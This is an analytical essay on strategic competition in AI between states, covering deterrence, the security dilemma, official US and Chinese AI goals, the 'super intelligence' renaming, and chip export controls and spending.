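# What states seek from competition in AI, and how hidden goals affect deterrence

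## Strategic competition, deterrence and why a rival's goals matter

Strategic competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the sustained rivalry between states, short of open war, for advantage in building and using the technology. The main rivals are the United States and China. For example, the United States restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China, which holds China back even as American firms continue to trade with it. Leaders often describe the rivalry as a race but rarely say what they would do after winning it. A state's goal for AI could be safety from attack, wealth or dominance over its neighbours, and outsiders often cannot tell which. This matters because the effect of a threat or promise depends on what the other side wants and fears.

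### A rival's large project

Two hypothetical states, A and B, distrust each other but are at peace. A's intelligence service reports that B is building a data centre several times larger than any it has run, with a new power station beside it, and that a few hundred of B's best researchers have stopped publishing. B's government says the project will serve medicine and materials science. A's leaders can ignore the project, match it with their own, threaten B with consequences if it continues, or open talks.

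Each of A's choices makes sense for some of the goals B might have. Ignoring the project is safe if B's account of it is true. Matching it protects A if B wants a military lead, but if B was building out of fear of A, a matching project gives B more to fear. Talks use up months that A will need if B is only playing for time.

Real governments have produced similar cases. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the "Genesis Mission", which pools American AI infrastructure to speed up scientific discovery. According to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*, the order also places the United States in a decisive technological race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that a year earlier the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,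 had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire human-level AI. The recommendation did not itself create a programme, but an analyst in Beijing still has to decide whether the two documents are connected.

### Threats, promises and attacks

Deterrence means persuading another state not to act. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act look futile. For example, B could copy its models to several hidden sites so that A expects sabotage to destroy very little. Deterrence by punishment makes the likely retaliation seem to outweigh any gain. For example, B could warn A that it will answer sabotage with missiles aimed at A's power stations. Most governments use both. Hidden intentions weaken deterrence by punishment more, because an opponent can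 often see a defence but has to guess whether the other side would retaliate.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that to coerce a rival, a state must convince it both that defiance will be punished and that compliance will be met with restraint. The promise of restraint is called an assurance. For example, A might assure B that it will call off a cyberattack it has prepared if B admits inspectors. If B expects the attack either way, it has no reason to give in. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, argues that steps that make a threat more credible and more severe tend to undermine the assurance. For example, if A plants malicious code in B's power grid to prove it is serious, the code will still be there after B complies.

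A state that wants only to be safe can still frighten its rivals. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the means by which a state protects itself make others less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whether or not Britain intended this. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw it as purely offensive. He reasoned that a German victory at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was directed against Britain, but argues that the British overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

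Scholars disagree about how often the security dilemma is severe. Jervis thought that its severity varied with how vulnerable a state is. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until a state proved aggressive, while Austria, which bordered strong powers, could not. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, holds that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If Rosato is right, A can learn almost nothing about what B wants from the mere fact that B is competing. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), adds that rivals cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

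A preventive attack is the use of force, sabotage or cyberattack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. State A would be making one if its hackers corrupted the training of state B's next model. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues distinguishes this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it believes an attack on itself is coming. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a proposed form of deterrence based on a standing threat of such sabotage between rivals.

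Miscalculation is a decision to threaten, arm or attack based on a wrong belief about the other side. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, gives a case in which both sides were wrong. Stalin authorised the North Korean invasion of 1950 because he was convinced that the United States would not resist, and Western leaders then mistook the invasion for proof that he would run high risks to expand.

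### Four things A does not know

State A may not know state B's goals, capabilities, resolve or red lines, and each of these gaps leads to a different kind of mistake.

Suppose state A wrongly concludes that state B is seeking dominance, when B's leaders want new medicines and some protection against A. A issues a threat. B responds by putting its AI project under army guard and refusing to answer questions, and A's analysts treat both responses as confirmation that B wants dominance. A could also make the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice. If A believes the project is for medicine when B's leaders mean to use their lead to coerce a neighbour, A loses the two years in which it could have caught up easily.

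If A is wrong about B's capabilities, it responds on the wrong scale or at the wrong time. The data centre may stand half empty because B cannot buy enough chips, so A's crash programme responds to a threat that does not exist. Or B may have found a far more efficient method in a small laboratory that A's satellites never photographed. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could enter a war each believing that it had a good chance of winning. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that the actual pace of progress matters less for deterrence than what leaders believe about it.

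Resolve is a state's willingness to bear costs and risks over a given issue. Cebul and colleagues note that some theorists measure it by the highest risk of a breakdown that a state will accept in bargaining, and others by its willingness to endure costs. A can misjudge B's resolve on either measure. Suppose A threatens trade sanctions and expects B to yield within a month, but B's leaders think the project decides whether their state survives, and they absorb the loss. A must then escalate or let everyone see that its threat was empty, without having planned for either.

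A redline is a limit whose crossing is supposed to bring a response. Suppose state A disables the cooling system at state B's data centre, believing this too minor to provoke retaliation, but two technicians die. B's leaders had privately agreed that deaths on their own soil would call for a missile strike. A public redline might have prevented this, but Mueller explains that governments hesitate to draw one because an opponent can then safely do anything short of it, and because leaders like to keep their options open. He also suspects that the would-be attacker is not the only one unsure of the threshold for a severe response, and a defending government may itself learn where its line is only after an attacker has crossed it.

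Of the four gaps, the one about goals is the hardest to work around. If A's spies learned how good B's models are, how much harm B will tolerate and what would make it use force, A would know how to threaten B safely but not whether to do so. Mazarr and colleagues reached a similar view after examining 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country from attack, and studying four episodes in depth. They concluded that the potential aggressor's motives are the first and in some ways the decisive variable. Desperation over threats to security or status seemed to drive aggression more often than opportunism did. However, their cases concern invasions, which are much easier to recognise than a dangerous data centre, and they judged motives with hindsight that A does not have. For AI, the finding is therefore only a reason to ask about motives early.

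### Security seekers and expansionist states

A security-seeking state wants to keep what it has and would stop competing if it felt safe. An expansionist state wants to change the existing order in its favour and would use a lead to do so. Jervis based two rival models of conflict on this difference, and the opening case shows why it matters.

Suppose A announces that it will disable B's data centre unless work stops by spring. If B is expansionist, its leaders began the project because a lead seemed easy to gain and they had a use for it, perhaps in a dispute over an island. The threat adds the risk of a fight, and they will wait if the island isn't worth that risk and the effort of the project. If B is a security seeker, its leaders began the project because they feared what A would do once it was ahead, and the threat gives them evidence for that fear. Stopping now looks more dangerous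 than before, so they move the work underground, double the budget, and perhaps consider striking first. A friendly offer would give a security seeker a reason to stop, but an expansionist state would accept the offer and keep building.

This is only a tendency. Some expansionist governments cannot be deterred; Jervis notes that Nazi Germany was willing to risk its own survival for a chance to remake the world. A threat can also restrain a frightened state if it comes with a believable assurance, which is why Mazarr and colleagues recommend a "firm but flexible" posture.

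A state's confidence in its own good intentions makes it harder to judge a rival's goals. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. On that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of planned aggression. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They were so worried about needless conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

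The distinction is rough, as Jervis acknowledges. Few states are wholly content, and most will take a gain that requires almost no sacrifice. States may also expand to feel secure. If two governments each feel safe only with the larger army, both may sincerely want peace but be unable to agree on terms. The same holds if each feels safe only when ahead in AI. Whether a state's aims look offensive or defensive can even depend on how far back one traces its motives. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, put missiles in Cuba partly to press the West over Berlin, which looks offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Even a correct judgment of a state's goals may not stay correct, since leaders can change their minds and cannot bind their successors.

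### AGI and superintelligence

Much of the worry about a decisive lead concerns AI that, by most accounts, does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Governments and analysts use both terms loosely. The editors of the September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues let each contributor define AGI, and the forecasts in it range from the end of 2027, for work done on a computer, to 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who gave the earliest date, avoids resting his argument on either term because people use them to mean so many different things. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers say AGI has already arrived. US official texts since September 2026 have added to the confusion by using "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. If a government set its redline at "AGI",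 its rival could not tell where that line was.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Official texts and speeches show what a government claims to want, but they are easy to produce and often aimed at voters or investors as much as at foreign rivals. Conduct, such as budgets and export rules, is harder to fake because it shows what a government will give up money or trade to pursue. It still does not settle motive, because, as Jervis observes, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. He therefore directs scholars of the Cold War to the archives. The comparable files on AI are mostly closed, so analysts have to rely on older rivalries, even though warships and language models differ in many ways.

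Deterrence theory and game models show what follows from their assumptions. A model in which both players know each other's aims can be logically sound and still not apply to A's situation. Wargames, surveys and simulations show how people, or AI models playing national leaders, behave in artificial settings, where misreading the other side causes no real destruction.

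## What governments say they want from AI

Official strategies are the easiest evidence to get about what governments want from AI, because governments publish a great deal about it. In most of these documents, they promise leadership, dominance or victory without describing an outcome that anyone could check. It helps to ask what each government would have to see before it could say it had succeeded.

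### Eight goals

Strategy documents contain at least eight goals, and most governments pursue several at once. The table defines each goal by what would count as success.

| Goal | What would count as success | Could two rivals both succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Higher productivity and living standards | Yes |
| Military advantage | Forces that would beat the rival's because of AI | No |
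| Protection against a rival's lead | No rival can use AI to coerce or disarm the state | Yes, in principle |
| Regime or domestic security | The government keeps control at home | Usually |
| Control of standards and supply chains | Other countries build on the state's chips, models and technical rules | No |
| Technological independence | No foreign government can cut off what the state needs for AI | Yes |
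| Prestige | Other countries regard the state as a leading scientific power | Partly |
| A decisive lead through AGI | The state gets AGI first and gains an advantage that rivals cannot undo | No |

The last column matters for how a rival should respond. Two countries can both grow richer, but only one can have the stronger army, so a state that seeks military advantage gives its rival a reason to resist even if its motives are defensive. Goals in different rows can also conflict. China can become independent of American chips only if the United States loses some of its control over the supply chain, so American officials see this goal as a loss even though it seems modest to Chinese officials.

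Military advantage and protection against a rival's lead are probably the hardest goals to tell apart, because a state pursuing either one buys the same chips and hires the same researchers until its rival cannot coerce it. After that, a state that wants protection should be content, while one that wants advantage will keep going.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the subject differently. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China:

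- to innovate, which they treat as the race for AGI
- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to spread it through the economy while managing the disruption
- to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use
- to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety, and which both should avoid

They think the United States narrowly leads the first race and is in a far more precarious position in the other four. For example, China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers cheap, "good enough" systems to developing countries that American investors neglect.

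The first four races correspond roughly to four of the eight goals: a lead through AGI, military advantage, growth, and control of standards and supply chains. The fifth is a hazard that no state wants. No race corresponds to regime security, independence or prestige, which makes sense in a list meant to advise Washington. The bigger difference is that Kahl and Mitre sort the races by field of activity rather than by goal. A state could try to win the race to put AI into its armed forces in order to defend its coast or to seize its neighbour's, so knowing which race a government is running is not enough to tell what it wants.

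Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to speak of winning "the AI future" because he sees no clear end point. He is sceptical only of the idea that awakening a superintelligence would give one side a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is the one goal in the table with anything like a finishing line. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that Americans tend to define the competition as a race to AGI, and that who is ahead may depend on the definition.

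### The United States

The second Trump administration has used the word "dominance" about AI since its first week. Its order of January 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), made it policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing. Dominance was a means to those three goals in the order, but by July 2025 it had become an end. The officials who signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described their objective as achieving the president's "vision of global AI dominance". In December Trump opened another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by stating, without listing the domains, that leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains".

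This ambiguity affects whether the United States and China could reach an agreement. If dominance is a means to security, the United States might accept less of it in return for a reliable agreement. If dominance is the goal itself, no agreement between equals would satisfy the United States, and China would gain nothing by offering one.

The Action Plan is the fullest American statement and contains nearly all the goals in the table. Its introduction promises new drugs and materials and a higher standard of living. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It makes recommendations on using AI in the Defense Department, enforcing export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House also asks intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects that may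 affect national security, which suggests some concern about being surprised. The plan also appeals to prestige, with a comparison to the space race and a promise of "a renaissance" in which AI helps scholars read ancient scrolls.

The space race is a poor guide to what winning would mean in AI. A Moon landing is a single public event on a known date, but a country with the largest AI ecosystem has to keep it the largest, and its rival never has to concede. The plan's introduction gives no figure for how large the American lead should be and does not mention AGI, although the next chapter opens by requiring that America have the world's most powerful AI systems. The plan's epigraph, a quotation from Trump, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That phrase gives a Chinese official who fears American power no indication of what would become of China afterwards.

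In a more concrete test quoted by Kahl and Mitre, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the United States is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses China's. When the White House (2025) released the plan, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, likewise said the world should continue to run on American technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) interprets the plan as a change of strategy, from the Biden administration's heavy reliance on restricting exports of advanced chips to actively promoting American technology abroad. Both administrations said they were protecting American leadership, but for a country such as Saudi Arabia their policies were close to opposites.

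In the Genesis Mission order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into a platform for AI research. The stated benefits include faster discovery, national security, "energy dominance" and a better return on public research spending. He compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, as the commission that recommended a programme for human-level AI had done earlier. The order concerns fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials, so the comparison may only be a familiar way to describe a big project. But foreign readers also know that the Manhattan Project was secret and produced a bomb.

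The defence strategy has a clearer goal, which is military advantage. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued a memorandum on making the US military an "AI-first" force. He ordered seven fast projects, including work on drone swarms and on AI agents for planning campaigns, and wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what their developers intend. The purpose of the military advantage remains open, because a force built to these instructions could defend Taiwan, deter an attack on the United States or put pressure on a rival in peacetime, and the preparations would look much the same.

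Two documents from June 2026 sound more defensive. An order on AI innovation and security (Federal Register, 2026) concentrates on hardening government and private computer systems and preventing adversaries from stealing American intellectual property. Even so, Trump wrote that the cybersecurity effort would enhance both national security and "our global AI dominance". The other document is a memorandum on AI in national security. The fact sheet that accompanied it, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (White House, 2026), stresses civil liberties and a chain of command that runs from voters through the president to the soldier, but the heading over its list of related policies again refers to "American AI dominance". Neither text indicates whether the administration would stop once its networks were secure.

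Trump's summary, "whoever wins AI wins", gives no reason for seeking victory in AI beyond victory itself. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports a more specific version, in which the main thing in the race is beating China. By that standard, any lead over China, however small, would be a success, and a world in which both countries were rich and safe but China was slightly ahead would be a failure.

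### China

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Foreigners still cite it more than any other Chinese text on AI, though it predates large language models. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The word usually translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", so the 2030 goal could mean first place or a place among the leaders.

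Most of the 2017 plan is about economic growth, but it also covers military uses through closer links between civilian and defence research. It is more explicit about domestic security than any American counterpart. The State Council expected AI to detect shifts in public mood early and to play an irreplaceable part in maintaining social stability. This goal has little to do with the United States, but it can still affect Washington if, as Kahl and Mitre warn, China exports the same surveillance and censorship tools to other governments.

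China's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 promotes the use of AI in scientific research, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council set a target for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, with a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. How to measure penetration is debatable, but China could reach these levels whether or not the United States was ahead. The obvious goals are growth and better administration. The initiative does not establish whether China is also racing to AGI, since a government can promote adoption in public and pursue a frontier project elsewhere.

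China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts more weight on independence. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software, and for carrying out AI Plus in full. Chinese leaders usually speak of "self-reliance and strength" in science and technology. These are different goals, because China would achieve self-reliance once foreigners could no longer cut it off, but it could always seek more strength.

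Chinese proposals on global governance belong partly under standards and partly under prestige. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed forming exclusive groups to keep other countries from developing AI, and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Both clauses describe American export controls without naming them. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing offered to host in Shanghai. A government could make that offer because it sincerely believed in shared rules, or because it wanted to write the rules itself and weaken the restrictions on its chip supply. The United States has responded with suspicion. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael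 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward "global governance".

The main diplomatic text on military AI is a position paper that China submitted to a United Nations arms-control conference in December 2021. In it, China urges all countries, especially major powers, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI, and warns of strategic miscalculation. Less than a year later, in his report to the Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. A state can build such weapons without seeking an absolute advantage, so the two positions are compatible. But "absolute" leaves room for a very large advantage, and the paper includes no way to check compliance. An American planner who already distrusts China will give the paper little weight, and a Chinese diplomat could likewise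 discount Washington's talk of human flourishing.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article by the sociologist Edemilson Paraná (2026) in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then persuade Washington to restrict more. This is a reasonable application of the security dilemma. It also suits Beijing, because it presents Chinese progress as a reaction and lifting the restrictions as the remedy.

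### Other states

Few other governments expect to lead the world in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that middle powers will try to build AI outside the great powers' rivalry, at the risk of being harmed by it. Middle powers' official texts only partly fit this prediction, since several of these governments are trying to integrate as closely as they can into the American system.

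The most famous statement about winning in AI came from Vladimir Putin, who told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People less often quote what he said next, that he would not want anyone to monopolise it and that Russia would share its knowledge. Russia's national strategy, which he approved in 2019 and revised in 2024, is about growth, security and a domestic industry. In November 2025 he warned against critical dependence on foreign models. Because sanctions have cut Russia off from the best chips, these goals amount to seeking independence, though Putin advertised larger ambitions in 2017.

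India wants independence in AI mainly to support development. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 1.25 billion dollars, much of it to give researchers and start-ups subsidised access to processors. The mission also supports models trained for Indian languages. Success would mean useful services for farmers, patients and students that do not depend entirely on a foreign company, which India could provide without overtaking the United States or China.

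The European Union comes closer to claiming a lead. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become an "AI continent" and a global leader, and announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros of investment, including 20 billion for very large data centres. The EU also hopes that foreign companies will adopt its rules, as many did with its privacy law. Its AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, because member states are responsible for defence. The EU therefore has stated goals for growth, independence and standards, but hardly any common text on the military goals that would matter most to a rival.

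In January 2025, Britain's government accepted a plan for the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and to increase publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030. Later that year, Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States under which American companies promised to build much of the new capacity. Together, the plan and the agreement suggest that Britain wants a valued place in the American system, with enough capability of its own to bargain over the terms.

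The Gulf states are the clearest case of this. The United Arab Emirates has a strategy to become a world leader in AI by 2031, and Saudi Arabia founded a state-backed company, Humain, in May 2025 to build data centres and models. Both have money and energy but need American chips. Kahl and Mitre's Foreign Affairs article *The Real AI Race* recounts that Sacks justified selling them those chips by the need "to win the AI race". The same shipment could then serve Abu Dhabi's goals of growth and prestige and Washington's goal of controlling the supply chain. Chinese officials had to decide whether the Gulf states were simply buying chips or joining an American bloc.

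### "SI" and "AI"

American vocabulary about AI became harder to interpret in September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed.

In the White House account, which Stan quotes, the new forum for discussing the technology's risks and benefits is called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a separate channel is meant for SI incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly the same, but it has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits "related to AI" and a channel for "AI incidents". Both texts provide for another exchange by or in November.

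The White House added that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's eight-item list includes no such agreement. Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). When reporters asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson politely declined to adopt the term, saying that Beijing respected the American choice. In Xinhua's report of the answer, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson continues to say "AI" and speaks of seeking consensus as the technology develops.

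Trump signed the order, titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. It requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules and contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump used the definition of AI already in US law to define the new term. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films. Kratsios was given 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

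The term "super intelligence" can now refer to a film recommender or to a machine that far exceeds human ability. If an American president had said in 2025 that no adversary may be allowed to lead in super intelligence, a Chinese analyst would have taken this as a statement about a decisive lead, and perhaps as a red line. After the order, the same statement might mean only that the president wants American companies to sell more software. Conversely, if Washington did decide to build a superintelligence in the older sense, it could announce the project openly and many foreign readers would assume it meant ordinary AI.

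The incident channel has a similar problem. Under the statutory meaning, a failed hospital chatbot could count as an SI incident, while under the older meaning almost nothing could yet. Berkowitz and Stan both note that the White House did not define an incident, and Xinhua's text has no definition either. Negotiators could fix this with a paragraph of agreed examples, so the two names are not a serious obstacle in themselves. But they show that two governments can agree to the same sentence while using different words for its key term, and neither word is enough to tell what the government using it wants the technology for.

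### What official texts cannot show

The September order was partly aimed at Americans. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes *Politico* as saying that Trump was trying to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. He had also asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and Stanciuc notes that the order cites no other consultation. The new name was probably domestic marketing, so it would give a foreign analyst little evidence of a programme to build superintelligence.

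Race language has domestic uses as well. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from just after the 2025 inauguration, in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that America "must win the AI war". Companies that want cheaper power, faster permits and lighter regulation have good reason to talk this way, as do officials who want money from Congress. Chinese texts are also written for particular audiences. A five-year plan shows provincial officials what will earn them funds and promotion, while a proposal for a world organisation is aimed at developing countries that resent American controls. Both can be true, but each presents the goal that its audience will like best.

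Official texts also list goals such as prosperity, security and dominance in a single sentence without ranking them, and the ranking is what a rival most needs to know. Suppose that China offered to stop work on some military system if the United States relaxed its chip controls. A US government that cared most about safety might accept, while one that cared most about market share might prefer to keep the controls. The January 2025 policy sentence is consistent with either response. The officials who drafted it may not have agreed on a ranking, in which case there was none for a rival to discover.

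Above all, a government can easily issue such statements whatever its aims, so they are weak evidence of what it wants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese analyst thinks the United States is equally likely to be expansionist or to want only security. The analyst believes that an expansionist United States would write of "dominance" 90 percent of the time, and that one that wants only security would do so 80 percent of the time, because voters and Congress like to hear it. On reading the word, the analyst should raise the probability that the United States is expansionist from 50 percent to about 53 percent, or 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40). The same reasoning applies to an American reading China's 2021 paper, since a state with aggressive plans would also have good reason to publish it.

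A strategy's instructions to officials, such as deadlines, budgets and reporting duties, are better evidence of a government's intentions than the preamble, because a government that gives its own ministries false orders wastes their time. By that standard, the June 2026 order was about computer security, because it gave the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to make defending those systems against advanced AI a priority. Such instructions still don't show why a government wants something done. The Action Plan's request for intelligence on foreign frontier projects would make sense whether the government feared a Chinese breakthrough or was choosing targets.

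## What states' conduct shows, and why it fits several goals

Governments also act on AI by paying for computers, withholding chips and buying weapons. Their conduct up to late 2026 rules out a few simple accounts of their goals, such as that China wants AI only for growth, or that the United States will give up any amount of trade to reach AGI first. But most of what China and the United States have done fits several of the eight goals.

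### Spending on computing

Private companies pay for most of the computing. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (*Fortune*, 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about 220 billion dollars for Amazon, up to 205 billion for Alphabet, about 170 billion for Microsoft and up to 145 billion for Meta. The total is roughly 740 billion, up from about 410 billion in 2025, though some of it pays for things other than AI. Public programmes are far smaller. China's third national chip fund, founded in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about 47 billion dollars) to invest over many years, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included 13.4 billion dollars for autonomous systems.

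Company spending fits economic growth best, since shareholders expect to earn the money back from customers. It is weak evidence about whether a government seeks a decisive lead. A government that wanted to reach AGI first might see no need for its own programme while companies were already building the data centres, so the small public share of spending doesn't show that Washington lacks that goal. Chinese firms spend much less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of the largest, promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about 53 billion dollars) over three years. An American analyst could conclude either that China isn't racing or that it would like to race but can't buy enough chips.

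### Chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a long tightening trend that has moved "in fits and starts". In April 2025 the second Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier rules, then lifted the ban that summer. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

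Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200 chips had reached China. One reason was that China did not want many. In August, Chinese officials let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, one licence at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the US is thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200-family chips in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them.

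In the same week of November 2026, the United States restricted a different route to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H200s would reach the threshold, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts most sales to American-owned buyers there.

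The restrictions fit the goals of military advantage and protection against a Chinese lead. The H200 sales fit the goal of controlling the supply chain, because a Chinese firm that builds on Nvidia's chips stays dependent on them, and the sales also brought in revenue. They are evidence against the view that the United States is single-mindedly racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that repeated loosening of the controls suggests that Washington "has not consistently adopted a racing posture", but they published in October, and the November rule points the other way. An analyst in Beijing who inferred American goals from conduct would have had good reason to revise the estimate within a month.

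China's reluctance to accept the chips is at least as informative. Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. That choice makes training slower or more expensive for Chinese developers, so it is fairly strong evidence that technological independence matters to Chinese leaders.

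### Chinese chips and models

Outsiders do not have a reliable count of the AI chips that China makes. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, about half again as many as Kessler's maximum. Making chips at home fits the goal of independence, but it also helps with nearly every other goal in the typology, because a state can do little with AI without chips.

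Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Giving models away fits the goals of growth and prestige. It also fits the goal of controlling standards, because a start-up in Nairobi that builds its product on a free Chinese model may keep using it.

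Letting companies publish their models is evidence that a government is not seeking a decisive lead, since a government that expected a model to give it lasting power over its rivals would be unlikely to let a company share that model with them. This evidence is weaker for a country that is behind. China loses little by publishing a model when American companies already have a better one. The evidence would be much stronger if Chinese models took the lead and their makers kept publishing them.

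### Weapons and war

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), it found that state-owned defence groups and research institutes remained leading suppliers, but that many repeat winners were younger companies with no declared state ownership. The notices cover only purchases the military chose to publish, so they probably understate the most sensitive work.

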